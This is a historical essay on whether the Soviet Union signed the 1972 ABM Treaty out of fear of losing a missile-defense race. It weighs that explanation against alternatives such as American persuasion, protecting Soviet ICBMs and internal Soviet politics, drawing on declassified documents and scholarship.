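# Did the Soviet Union sign the ABM Treaty because it feared losing a missile-defense race?

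## Missile defense and the two superpowers before 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to very small defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It stayed in force until June 2002, when the United States withdrew.

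Missile defense arose in response to the long-range ballistic missile, which the United States and the Soviet Union could each launch from a silo on land (an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM) or from a submarine. The missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space on a path set by gravity and falls back into the atmosphere at several kilometers a second. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries.

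In the early 1950s both governments were building air defenses designed for bombers and useless against missiles. According to a 2013 Carnegie Endowment chapter by Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, a group of Soviet marshals headed by the minister of defense warned the party's Central Committee of this and asked for work to begin on missile defense. A Ministry of Defense research institute had studied the idea in theory since 1949, and in December 1953 the Council of Ministers ordered a design bureau and an Academy of Sciences laboratory to develop ways to counter long-range missiles. The US Army started its own work on missile defense a few years later.

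### How an ABM system works

An ABM system uses radars, computers and interceptor missiles to try to destroy incoming warheads. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* describes the parts of one example, the American Safeguard system of 1969, and the order in which they worked.

The process started with Safeguard's perimeter acquisition radar, which could detect a warhead several thousand miles from its target and predict its path. It was a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, so it could follow many objects at once. As the warhead came nearer, the missile site radar, which was close to the interceptors, took over the tracking.

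The computers then had to decide which of the objects on the radar were warheads. An attacker can release metallic balloons, dummy warheads and chaff (clouds of thin metal strips that reflect radar beams) as decoys. Space has no air to slow a balloon, so it flies alongside a heavy warhead at the same speed. Decoys are meant to make the defenders waste interceptors, as Time's *THE ABM* explains.

Once the computers had picked out a target warhead, they calculated where an interceptor could meet it and assigned an interceptor. The missile site radar guided the interceptor to that point, and the system set off the interceptor's nuclear charge. According to the National Academies' account, the whole sequence took roughly 10 to 20 minutes from the first radar signal to the explosion.

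Safeguard had two kinds of interceptor. Spartan flew several hundred kilometers and met warheads above the atmosphere. Its charge had a yield of several megatons, so it could miss by a considerable distance and still destroy its target. There is no air at that height to carry a blast wave, so the damage came from radiation. Time's *How to Zap an ICBM* describes the X-rays from such explosions as a kind of curtain across the sky. Sprint was much smaller, with a range of 40 kilometers, a charge of a few kilotons and very high acceleration. It could wait until the warheads had entered the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away chaff and light decoys. This made the real warheads easier to identify but left very little time to intercept them, and a Sprint battery could protect only the area close around it.

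A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whether the attacker's or the defender's own, could black out the system's radars. The radars were also few, large and easy to damage, and the interceptors were useless without them.

### Why defenses mattered to both sides

Missile defense was appealing because it might save cities. By 1964, however, the American secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, was arguing that safety depended on "assured destruction," the ability of the United States to destroy a large part of Soviet cities and industry even after an all-out Soviet first strike. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union would acquire the same ability. The result would be mutual vulnerability, in which neither side has a reason to strike because the other could still destroy it in return.

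Even a fairly poor defense disturbs this arrangement. A system that could stop only a few dozen warheads would make little difference against a full attack of a thousand. But if its owner struck first and destroyed most of the other side's missiles on the ground, the defense might face only a few dozen warheads in return. Each government therefore had to worry that its rival's interceptors could weaken its own ability to retaliate, whatever the rival intended.

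*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, describes a memorandum that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent the president in May 1969. Kissinger wrote that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest" because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He worried that a president who faced heavier retaliation would be less resolute in a crisis.

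The other way to preserve the power to retaliate was to send more warheads than the defense could handle, mainly by using multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small maneuvering stage, which releases them one after another, each on a path to its own target. Because each one is a real warhead, the defender can't ignore it as he could a decoy that his radar had identified.

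McNamara came to prefer MIRVs because they were a surer way through Soviet defenses. According to the National Academies, the earlier American plan had relied on chaff and decoys, and there was some doubt about whether they would work. A heavy MIRV attack was certain to overwhelm any defense that engineers could then build. An early design for the Soviet defense of Moscow provided for as many as eight interceptors against each incoming warhead. At that rate, putting three warheads on a missile instead of one would increase the number of interceptors used against it from eight to 24.

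Burr explains that if both countries built nationwide defenses, each would want more missiles with more MIRVs to get through the other's defenses, and the extra warheads would create pressure for more ABM sites.

### The Soviet program

Practical work on missile defense in the Soviet Union began with a government order of February 1956. Engineers under the chief designer Grigory Kisunko built an experimental complex, System A, at the Sary Shagan test range on the shore of Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan. System A made its first successful interception on 4 March 1961, when its interceptor destroyed the warhead of an R-12, a Soviet intermediate-range missile, with a conventional fragmentation charge.

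The Soviet Union planned to deploy the A-35 system to protect Moscow. NATO called its interceptor Galosh. The first design, from 1959 and 1960, aimed to stop up to eighteen incoming warheads and needed three precision radars to track each one. Officers at the Ministry of Defense thought it too complicated for what it would achieve. Construction around Moscow nevertheless began in the early 1960s, and in 1964 the Soviet Union paraded a large interceptor through the capital for foreign observers to see.

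By then the threat was growing much faster than the defense. According to the Carnegie Endowment chapter, at the end of 1960 the United States had about 70 ballistic missiles that could reach Soviet territory. Five years later it had 800 Minuteman ICBMs and some 380 missiles on submarines. In the meantime, the designers revised the A-35 plan to call for sixteen launcher complexes with eight interceptors each, or 128 in all. Each complex was meant to destroy one missile.

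Moscow built half of that. The A-35 system that went into operation in 1974 had eight complexes and 64 interceptors. According to a 1985 Soviet document translated in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), even the upgraded version could stop only "a single ballistic missile from some directions".

Soviet designers also proposed defenses for the whole country. One proposal, Vladimir Chelomey's Taran, would have used ICBMs as interceptors. The government approved preliminary design work in 1963 and halted it in October 1964, when the Soviet leadership changed. The Soviet Union never deployed Taran or any later nationwide defense.

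### The American program

The first American system, Nike-Zeus, could destroy a warhead, and it first intercepted an ICBM in July 1962, but it could not handle many warheads at once. According to the chapter *NIKE-X SYSTEM* in the Bell Laboratories history of the project, the designers had assumed a fairly light attack, and the system could track only one target and one interceptor at a time. President Dwight Eisenhower had already refused to put it into production because it could not have coped with a large attack that included decoys.

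Its successor, Nike-X, was meant to fix this with phased-array radars, faster data processing and the short-range Sprint interceptor. It was still in development, though, and McNamara doubted that any version could protect American cities from the Soviet Union.

The program moved forward largely because of politics. In 1966 the Army and the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for authority to produce Nike-X, citing the construction around Moscow, and many in Congress agreed. McNamara persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to put the money in the budget but hold it back while the United States sought an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit such systems. When Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin appeared reluctant to limit defenses.

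In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would deploy a missile-defense system after all, called Sentinel. The announcement came at the end of a long speech that argued mostly against defending cities from a Soviet attack. Sentinel was to be a "thin" defense against the small missile force that China might have in the 1970s, and against an accidental launch. The Bell Laboratories chapter *SENTINEL SYSTEM* adds that the planners meant to extend it later to protect Minuteman silos from a Soviet attack.

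Few Americans paid much attention to missile defense until it was about to be deployed near their homes. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019) describes how an opponent named Mack, who worked with colleagues at the University of Washington, wrote to local newspapers and city officials to find out where the bases would go. By early summer 1968, he told a Seattle congressman that at least seven of the first ten announced locations were very close to population centers. The interceptors would carry nuclear warheads, and public opposition grew quickly.

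Nixon halted Sentinel for a review soon after he took office, and in March 1969 he replaced it with Safeguard. The radars and interceptors were the same. The purpose was not, since Safeguard would mainly protect missile silos and bomber bases, usually some way from large cities. *Ballistic-Missile Defense*, an article from the period, lists four objectives that Nixon announced:

- defending Minuteman missiles against a Soviet first strike;
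- defending bombers against Soviet submarine-launched missiles;
- defending the population against a Chinese attack;
- defending it against an accidental launch by any nuclear power.

The administration planned twelve missile-defense sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Congress began to pay for two sites, at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and Malmstrom, Montana. The United States completed only the Grand Forks site and shut it down soon afterwards.

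### The treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and led to two agreements on the same day in May 1972. One of them, the ABM Treaty, covered defenses. Its text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, defines an ABM system broadly, as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and commits each country not to deploy one to defend its national territory.

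Each side was allowed two exceptions, one site around its capital and another around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each site. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not combine into a regional defense.

In practice, neither country wanted both sites. The Soviet Union had no plans to defend its silos, and Congress had little interest in paying for a site at Washington. In July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *ABM Treaty*.

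The Interim Agreement on offensive arms accompanied the treaty. For five years, it froze each side's missile launchers at roughly the number that side already had or was building. It did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so both countries could still deploy MIRVs.

The American decision to sign is fairly easy to understand. McNamara had never believed in defending cities, Congress had come close to canceling Safeguard, and the United States had been the first to propose limits. The Soviet decision is more puzzling. The Soviet Union had started building a missile defense around Moscow years before the United States began work on any site, and its leaders had argued that missile defense was moral because its purpose was to save lives. Yet less than five years after Kosygin was reluctant to limit missile defenses at Glassboro, Brezhnev signed a treaty of unlimited duration that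 ruled out anything more than a token defense.

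## The case that Moscow signed because it expected to lose

One explanation for the Soviet decision is that leaders in Moscow thought the United States would win a race in missile defense, so they chose not to run it. The argument has five parts:

1. Soviet leaders judged that American ABM technology was better than theirs.
2. They expected the gap to last.
3. Matching the United States would have cost more than they were willing to pay.
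4. American MIRVs would have defeated Soviet defenses anyway.
5. A treaty was therefore better than a race.

Worse technology gives a country a reason to sign a treaty only if the country doesn't expect to catch up and building more equipment to compensate would be too expensive. The Soviet Union tended to compensate in this way with nuclear weapons.

At least one person on the Soviet side heard an American cost estimate quite early. In a recollection published by PIR Center (2024), a Russian research organization, he describes a January 1964 lunch with William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Foster argued that both countries could do without a major ABM system, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. PIR Center adds in its own text that American reasoning eventually reached Soviet leaders, which is an alternative to fear as an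 explanation for the signing.

MIRVs made the Soviet position worse because they multiplied the number of interceptors a Soviet defense needed and made an American defense more dangerous. The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on ICBMs in fixed silos. Accurate MIRVs would let the United States destroy more of those silos in a first strike, leaving fewer missiles for American interceptors to stop.

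The United States was also ahead in deploying MIRVs. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025), a history of later arms talks, reports that the United States put them on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. The Soviet Union first deployed them on ICBMs in 1974 and on submarine missiles only in 1979. If a missile-defense race had begun in 1972, only the United States would have had MIRVs in service.

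If MIRVs can overwhelm any defense, however, Moscow could have ignored Safeguard and waited until it had MIRVs of its own. The argument works only if Soviet leaders worried about the years before their MIRVs were ready, or believed that American engineers would one day build a defense that could stop MIRVs.

If the Soviet Union signed because it was behind and feared losing, it might well have refused had it been ahead. A belief that missile defense was futile for everybody would have given it a reason to sign even if it was ahead.

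### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

Nixon and Kissinger acted on something close to this explanation. They mainly wanted to limit Soviet ICBMs, which were growing quickly in number. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control*, they insisted on linking limits on defenses to limits on offensive missiles, and argued that Safeguard gave them the leverage to win limits on the Soviet missile force.

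Other parts of the administration reasoned the same way. A Defense Department memorandum kept open the option of building all twelve Safeguard sites and described the ABM programs as an incentive for the Soviets to negotiate seriously. A State Department paper of January 1970 warned that if Congress refused to pay for the next phase of Safeguard, and the Russians concluded that the system had little chance of going ahead, their incentive to limit ABM systems "might be reduced almost to the vanishing point."

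By 1972 the American missile-defense program gave Washington little leverage. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, says that the administration could not have got the full Safeguard program through Congress "under any circumstances." Even a four-site version drew support mainly as a bargaining chip. A newer scheme to protect silos with short-range interceptors was still a concept, years from being ready. The United States was therefore giving up a system that it probably could not have built. Soviet leaders could have learned this, because much of the fight in Congress took place in public.

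According to the same notes, the outcome was a good bargain because the agreements interrupted Soviet programs and did not touch American MIRVs or a planned new submarine missile. An administration would want to describe its own treaty this way, so the notes are weak evidence of who did better. Burr records that when Kissinger briefed Congress on 15 June 1972, he instead told members that the treaty removed an area of "potentially dangerous defensive competition" and gave both countries less reason to add offensive missiles.

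A bargaining chip works as long as the other side wants it gone, so Safeguard could have worked as one even if Moscow did not expect to lose a missile-defense race. Moscow could have disliked Safeguard because it weakened Soviet retaliation, or because it would start an expensive contest with no winner.

American officials were also guessing about what Moscow wanted, sometimes wrongly. In 1970 the United States offered to limit ABM systems to the defense of national capitals. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviet Union to reject the offer, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. But *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) recounts that the Soviet delegation immediately accepted the principle of keeping defenses very small. If Kissinger could misjudge Moscow on this, his belief that Safeguard frightened the Soviet leadership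 is weak evidence that it did.

Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who served on the SALT delegation and later wrote a history of the period, takes the more cautious view that fear of American technology was one Soviet motive among several.

### The 1980s version: Moscow was stalling

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a large program of research on missile defense, including space-based weapons. Its supporters had to explain why the Soviet Union, which had its own missile defenses, objected so strongly to American ones. Some concluded that Moscow had never accepted the idea behind the ABM Treaty and had signed it to gain time.

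Richard Fisher (1989) writes in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the Soviets signed "almost surely because they wanted to stall the technologically superior missile defense program" of the United States. He argues that the Soviet Union generally trailed in weapons technology and used arms control to delay American deployments while it caught up.

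Fisher gives no evidence from 1972 for this motive and relies on what the Soviet Union did afterwards. He reports that since the treaty it had spent about as much on strategic defense as on offensive nuclear forces. In the 1980s, by his figures, Soviet spending on strategic defense came to more than $150 billion, against $20 billion for the United States. The Soviet Union had also built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the treaty. Fisher also gives an estimate that deploying a nationwide Soviet defense would have taken close to a decade in the early 1970s but only about two years by 1989.

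The spending figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Fisher acknowledges that a major portion of the money went to defense against aircraft, which the treaty did not limit, and that the Soviet Union still had not deployed a nationwide missile defense seventeen years after it supposedly signed to gain time. Any government worried that the other side might leave the treaty would probably continue its research, whatever its reasons for signing. Fisher was also writing to persuade Americans to fund SDI, after Congress had cut $5.6 billion from the program's budget over five years.

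Fisher's account also conflicts with the claim that Soviet leaders expected the gap to last. If they were stalling, they must have thought they could close it. A government that wants to catch up and then resume the race should want an easy way out of the treaty. But according to Maurer's history, American officials who hoped to eventually build better defenses insisted on a withdrawal clause, and the Soviet delegates argued that it was unnecessary. That suggests Moscow was content with permanent limits, though it isn't conclusive, because a government that planned to cheat wouldn't need a withdrawal clause either.

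### What American leaders wanted from arms control

Most scholars long described nuclear arms control as cooperation in which each superpower gave up weapons that might tempt it to strike first, making both safer. More recently, historians and political scientists drawing on declassified American documents have argued that US officials often used the talks to compete.

Maurer argues that a treaty can be a step toward disarmament, make war less likely by limiting the most dangerous kinds of weapons, or give one side an advantage. He finds that officials in the Nixon administration supported the ABM Treaty for different reasons. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the chief SALT negotiator, thought missile defenses were dangerous whoever owned them. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American strengths in precision manufacturing,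 electronics and digital computing would eventually produce a far better ABM system than the Soviet Union could build.

At first, Laird and Packard opposed any agreement that would prevent the full Safeguard program. By the autumn of 1969 they had decided that Congress would not pay for it, so they began to support strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to the few sites Congress would allow the United States. In the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed more willing to pay for defending silos, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer of strict limits. In 1971 the Defense Department asked for four American sites to every Soviet one. Later it proposed thousands of short-range interceptors around American silos while the Soviet Union kept only its site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

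This is good evidence that some senior Americans believed in their own technological lead and wanted to use it. It also complicates the fear argument, because Laird and Packard were afraid of losing too. They expected American engineers to build the better system but the Soviet Union to deploy more, because they thought Congress would limit American deployment. If Soviet leaders saw the politics in Washington the same way, they could have admired American radars and computers and still not expected to lose.

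Brendan Green, a political scientist, argues more broadly in his 2020 book *The Revolution that Failed* that the ability to retaliate was never completely secure. Because new technology might weaken it, he argues, both governments had reason to keep competing, and even a partial gain could worry the other side. This contradicts the usual theory that further competition is pointless once both countries can retaliate after any attack. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues debate the book with him in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021).

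Green argues that the two countries were suited to different kinds of arms race. The United States was good at turning advanced technology into weapons, but Congress limited how much it could spend. The Soviet government could take more resources from its economy and build in large numbers. American leaders therefore used arms control to cap the number of weapons and left their quality mostly unrestricted. Fiona Cunningham, one of the reviewers, notes that Green went through around 20,000 pages of archival documents to trace these decisions.

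The ABM Treaty seems at first not to fit Green's theory. Missile defense depended on radars and computers, where American quality should have mattered most, so American leaders who wanted a race in quality should have refused to limit it. Laird's and Packard's change of mind helps explain why they didn't refuse. A technical lead was of little use if Congress wouldn't pay to deploy the defenses.

Charles Glaser, another reviewer, doubts that the American approach was as deliberate as Green suggests. He cites Garthoff's report that Kissinger decided early to seek limits on ABM systems but not on MIRVs, partly because the Pentagon firmly opposed giving up MIRVs. If so, the United States kept its lead in MIRVs at least partly because of bargaining inside Washington. But Soviet planners had to deal with the MIRVs whatever the reason for them.

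### The evidence on Soviet beliefs

In another discussion of the book, which Mahnken introduces in *Book Review Roundtable*, Green writes that competition can push a rival into spending on things it does badly, and that American improvements in nuclear weapons had "a real political impact" on Soviet leaders. These claims would support the fear argument if they applied to missile defense before 1972. But his book's research is on American decisions, and the improvements he stresses are offensive ones, such as more accurate missiles and quieter submarines. When the reviewer Vipin Narang asked how the Soviet Union saw the competition, Green said a full answer would have to wait until Russia opened more of its archives.

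George Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, is skeptical that nuclear advantages influenced Moscow at all. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert worldwide, hoping to scare the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. Perkovich says the alert had no effect on the Soviet leadership. He also argues that the nuclear balance made almost no difference to the 1973 Middle East war or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

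These examples count against the idea that a nuclear lead lets a country coerce its rival in a crisis. They count less against the argument that Moscow signed out of fear, which is about what Soviet leaders chose to build and sign. A government can ignore a threat over Vietnam and still worry that its missiles won't get through the other side's defenses in ten years. Perkovich himself thinks the ABM Treaty helped the two countries avoid an even more wasteful arms race.

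Cameron comes closer to Soviet motives, but for a later period. He finds that in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) of the 1980s, the Soviet Union pushed to limit both sides' advanced offensive and defensive weapons because this would neutralize the areas where the United States was ahead. Soviet leaders worried about the combination of accurate American missiles and the defenses that SDI might produce. The fear argument attributes very similar reasoning to their predecessors. But by the time of START, the United States had had MIRVs for more than a decade and had announced a much more ambitious defense than Safeguard, so the Soviet position in those talks makes the argument more plausible but doesn't establish what Brezhnev thought in 1972.

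In the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union had about 900 operational ICBMs, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet attack forces, an American intelligence assessment, judged that Soviet leaders were interested in arms control because it could save resources and "protect their improved strategic position." A companion *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet defenses judged that the Soviet Union could not feasibly build a nationwide system able to cope with the full American missile force in the years the estimate covered. It judged that any deployment beyond Moscow would probably wait for a new system, and that its extent would depend heavily on cost.

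These estimates support the points about expense and the strength of an American attack. They don't show that anyone in Moscow thought American defenses were better, and the wish to protect an improved position suggests that the Soviet Union was pleased with its recent progress. The estimates are also outsiders' judgments, and Maurer describes the evidence on Soviet motives in arms control as "limited and mixed."

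### What each claim predicts

The claim about technology concerns what Soviet leaders believed, so an American lead alone would not prove it. If the claim is true, there should be evidence from before May 1972 that Soviet designers, officers or party leaders rated American radars, computers or interceptors above their own. Evidence that they dismissed the American Safeguard system as unworkable, or were confident in their own A-35 system, would count against it.

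If Soviet leaders expected the gap to last, they should have wanted a treaty that had no end date and covered future kinds of defense as well as the interceptors of 1972, because they would have expected to fall further behind in new technology. A preference for a short agreement, or for one that didn't restrict new technology, would better fit the theory that they were stalling.

If the cost claim is right, Soviet officials should have brought up cost when they discussed missile defense, and they should have cut or postponed their own plans before any treaty required it. The burden must also have looked heavier in Moscow than in Washington, or American spending must have looked likely to continue, because a nationwide defense was expensive for both countries.

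If American MIRVs led Moscow to sign, we would mainly expect Soviet doubts about defending Moscow to have grown as the MIRVs approached deployment. A failure by Soviet negotiators to fight hard for a MIRV ban wouldn't tell us much, since Smith later wrote that the armed forces of both countries wanted to keep MIRVs out of the agreement. MIRVs also explain why Moscow would give up on its own defenses, but not why it would need a treaty. It could have stopped building by itself, and the treaty was useful because it stopped the Americans.

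The last claim, that a treaty was better than a race, gives the clearest test, and the State Department paper of January 1970 had already set it out. If the claim is right, Soviet interest in limiting defenses should have risen when the American program moved forward and fallen when Congress threatened it. Soviet leaders should also have been willing to accept the ICBM limits that Nixon and Kissinger wanted in exchange for ABM limits.

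The same test can help separate fear of losing from a belief that missile defense was futile for everyone. If Moscow feared losing, it should have resisted limits while it was ahead and accepted them once it fell behind. Kosygin's reluctance to accept limits at Glassboro in June 1967, when the Soviet Union was building a defense and the United States had not yet decided to build one, fits that pattern. But it is equally consistent with Soviet leaders not yet being persuaded that defenses were dangerous.

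## Other explanations of the Soviet decision

The Soviet Union may have signed for reasons that had little to do with fear of losing a race. Soviet officials may have accepted the American view that missile defenses make both countries less safe. They may have mainly wanted to ensure that their own missiles could still reach the United States. Or the decision may have resulted from a fight within the Soviet government over money and factories.

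### Persuasion by the Americans

In the early 1960s, Soviet officials still considered missile defense moral. For years they heard Americans argue that missile defense drove both countries to build more missiles and made each side less confident that it could retaliate. One explanation for the Soviet decision to sign the treaty is that these officials rejected the argument at first but eventually came to believe it.

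The Soviet diplomat Yuri Nazarkin headed his country's delegation to the START talks from 1989. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, he quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and traces the change to Dobrynin's lunch with William Foster in January 1964. He writes that once American reasoning had reached Soviet leaders, the two governments compromised by agreeing to negotiate about defensive and offensive weapons together. They announced this on 1 July 1968.

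His account supports the explanation less than it seems to. He credits American reasoning only with the decision to start talks, almost four years before the treaty. The passage he quotes from Dobrynin covers only what Foster said, and the one drawback of ABM systems Foster mentions in it is their cost. A Soviet official could agree that the systems were too expensive without agreeing that Soviet cities should stay exposed.

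Raymond Garthoff, who talked with Soviet diplomats during SALT, concluded that Soviet political and military leaders thought a balance based on mutual deterrence was basically stable and the best way to prevent nuclear war. John Hines, who disagrees with part of this view, summarizes it this way in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with former Soviet officials.

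Soviet officials certainly knew the argument. *Pravda Told the Truth* (Tigay 2012), a master's thesis, compares transcripts of the talks with Soviet newspapers. The newspapers denounced American ABM policy as destabilizing, and the Soviet diplomats cited American newspapers to criticize American military policy. But it is easy to call the other side's weapons dangerous, and a better test of whether Soviet officials believed the argument is whether they thought their own country should remain open to attack.

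Hines's interviewees mostly said that the Soviet Union should not accept vulnerability to nuclear attack. General Andriian Danilevich, who spent 26 years on the General Staff, told him that the Soviet Union never considered vulnerability desirable. Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst, said that Soviet strategists never examined mutual assured destruction as a condition they should accept. These strategists thought the nuclear balance was unstable, because more accurate or more numerous missiles could upset it, and felt safe only with Soviet superiority.

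Soviet leaders knew that a nuclear war would destroy their country. Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which officers showed Brezhnev the results of an imagined American first strike, with 80 million Soviet citizens dead and 85 percent of industry gone. They then asked him to press a button to launch a practice retaliation. His hand trembled, and he asked Defense Minister Andrei Grechko several times whether this was really only an exercise. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, add that a 1968 Defense Ministry study found that the Soviet Union couldn't win a nuclear war even if it struck first. However, Brezhnev's fear could as easily have made him want a better defense as accept that his country was vulnerable.

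Garthoff and Hines may disagree partly because they spoke to different people. Garthoff relied on published material and on diplomats. The twenty interviewees whom Hines lists as most noteworthy are officers, analysts, industrial managers and party staff, with nobody from the Foreign Ministry. Soviet diplomats called their country's policy *sderzhivanie*, a Russian term for deterrence, but Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran the research institute of the missile forces, said that he and his colleagues didn't use the word for their own policy. They spoke of "not allowing" the United States to think it could attack without suffering a devastating blow. The American argument quite possibly persuaded the diplomats but not the generals.

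By the 1980s the two governments had swapped positions on missile defense. The Reagan administration wanted more freedom under the ABM Treaty to test SDI, while the Soviet Union insisted on the treaty as signed. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron writes that the Soviet idea of stability now emphasized mutual vulnerability in order to constrain Reagan's nuclear buildup. This argument, originally American, had become very useful to Moscow. Soviet officials may still have believed it sincerely, since people often believe what is convenient, but because it was so useful, we can't tell from their statements about stability whether the belief or the interest came first.

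If the Americans had persuaded Moscow that missile defenses cause an arms race, it would have seen all defenses as dangerous, including its own. It would then have signed even with better radars and interceptors than the Americans had, and it would still have wanted a treaty when Congress seemed likely to cancel Safeguard. A government that only feared losing the race would have lost interest in both cases. The two explanations can both be partly true, because an official who believes that defenses cause an arms race has even more reason to avoid them if he expects the other side to win the race.

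### Futile for everyone, or only for the Soviet Union

Someone who calls missile defense futile may mean that MIRVs would overwhelm either country's system, or that his own country's radars and computers aren't good enough, while the other country's might be.

A Soviet leader who thought missile defense would work for neither side had little reason to fear Safeguard. He could have stopped work on the A-35 and let the Americans spend money on a system that would not work. He might still have wanted a treaty, perhaps because his generals would demand interceptors for as long as the Americans were building them, or because Americans who trusted a useless defense might take more risks in a crisis. Only a leader who thought American defenses would work and Soviet ones would not had reason to fear losing the race. He had a much stronger reason to sign, because stopping Soviet work would not stop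 the Americans.

The American argument about stability is different again, since it applies even to a defense that works perfectly.

Soviet doubts about the A-35 are therefore hard to interpret. An engineer could report that the radars around Moscow can't track enough warheads without saying whether a better radar, built in the Soviet Union or in America, would solve the problem.

### A clear path for Soviet missiles

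By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building ICBMs in large numbers, and a working American defense would have made them less valuable. The treaty removed that danger for as long as it lasted. In return, the Soviet Union gave up defenses it mostly hadn't built and kept its site at Moscow. The Interim Agreement also left it free to put MIRVs on its missiles. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the growth in ICBM warheads that followed was central to the Soviet modernization program of the 1970s and helped provoke a massive American buildup.

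Soviet planners also had to consider how few of their missiles might survive an American attack. Nearly all of Hines's Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. In the late 1960s Soviet silos could withstand a blast pressure of about 28 pounds per square inch, compared with 284 for Minuteman silos. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed the science and technology committee of the missile forces, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full American attack, while the missile forces' institute estimated 10 percent.

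By those figures, a force of 1,000 missiles would be reduced to between 20 and 100. Hines doesn't date the calculation, so Kalashnikov may have made it after the treaty. But if it was even roughly right for 1972, a modest American defense could have stopped much of a Soviet retaliation. Moscow would then have had good reason to limit American interceptors, whether or not its own were better.

The treaty also appealed to Moscow politically because it treated the two countries as equals. Tigay finds that Soviet officials stressed the treaty's equality above every other point, and that *Pravda* and *Izvestiia* praised it for the same reason after the signing. He also cites the political scientist Nicolai Petro, who argues that Moscow sought arms talks to cancel out American superiority, and that SALT both prevented an ABM race and recognized the Soviet Union as an equal in strategic arms. The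 newspapers aren't independent evidence, since they followed the official line. Most governments would also describe a treaty they had just signed as fair. Still, the emphasis on equality fits Moscow's refusal to accept unequal numbers of ABM sites.

Hines's interviewees cast doubt on how much Moscow wanted equality for its own sake. Tsygichko believed that once the Soviet Union reached parity in the early 1970s, its leaders set out to get ahead, and he said that parity became official policy only after 1985. Danilevich agreed that the Soviet Union had sought superiority, "just as the U.S." did, and said it relied more on numbers than on quality. If they are right, Moscow may have valued the treaty less for confirming parity than for leaving the Soviet Union free to compete in offensive missiles, where numbers mattered a great deal.

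Roland Timerbaev, another Soviet diplomat, starts from almost the opposite premise to the fear explanation. In a remark that Nazarkin reprints, he recalls that when SALT began, the United States mainly wanted to limit missile defenses, while the Soviet Union wanted to limit offensive weapons. Timerbaev thinks this is easy to understand, because the Soviet Union "was making progress in mastering missile defense technology" and the United States had a huge advantage in offensive weapons. The two countries talked for a year and a half before agreeing, in May 1971, to concentrate on a permanent ABM treaty, with some restrictions on offensive weapons alongside it.

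If Timerbaev is right, the Soviet delegation arrived at SALT with missile defense as one of its strengths, which is hard to reconcile with a government already afraid of losing. But the Soviets could have been making progress without being ahead. Timerbaev also explains only what the two sides wanted at the start, not why Moscow later agreed to deal with missile defense first. By 1971 the American lead in offensive weapons had shrunk. His account is compatible with the fear explanation if Soviet leaders lost confidence in their defenses during the talks, but showing that would require separate evidence about what they thought of their own technology and the Americans'.

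In both the offensive explanation and the fear explanation, Soviet leaders thought American interceptors might stop at least some Soviet missiles. In the fear explanation, they gave up a defensive race they expected to lose, whereas a government that cared mainly about its missiles might have given up a race it could have won. We would expect such a government to have argued much harder over limits on ICBMs than over limits on interceptors. The Soviet missile buildup after 1972 doesn't help to decide between the explanations, since a government with either motive would probably have continued it.

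### The contest inside the Soviet government

Missile defense was a large industrial program that needed sponsors. Tigay quotes the historian Victor Gobarev, who credits its early success to lobbying by Soviet marshals, with support from leading figures in military industry and later from most of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. A project could also lose its sponsor, as Taran did. Nikita Khrushchev favored its designer, Chelomey, and the government halted the project in the same month that Khrushchev fell from power. Nothing obvious in the American program explains that timing.

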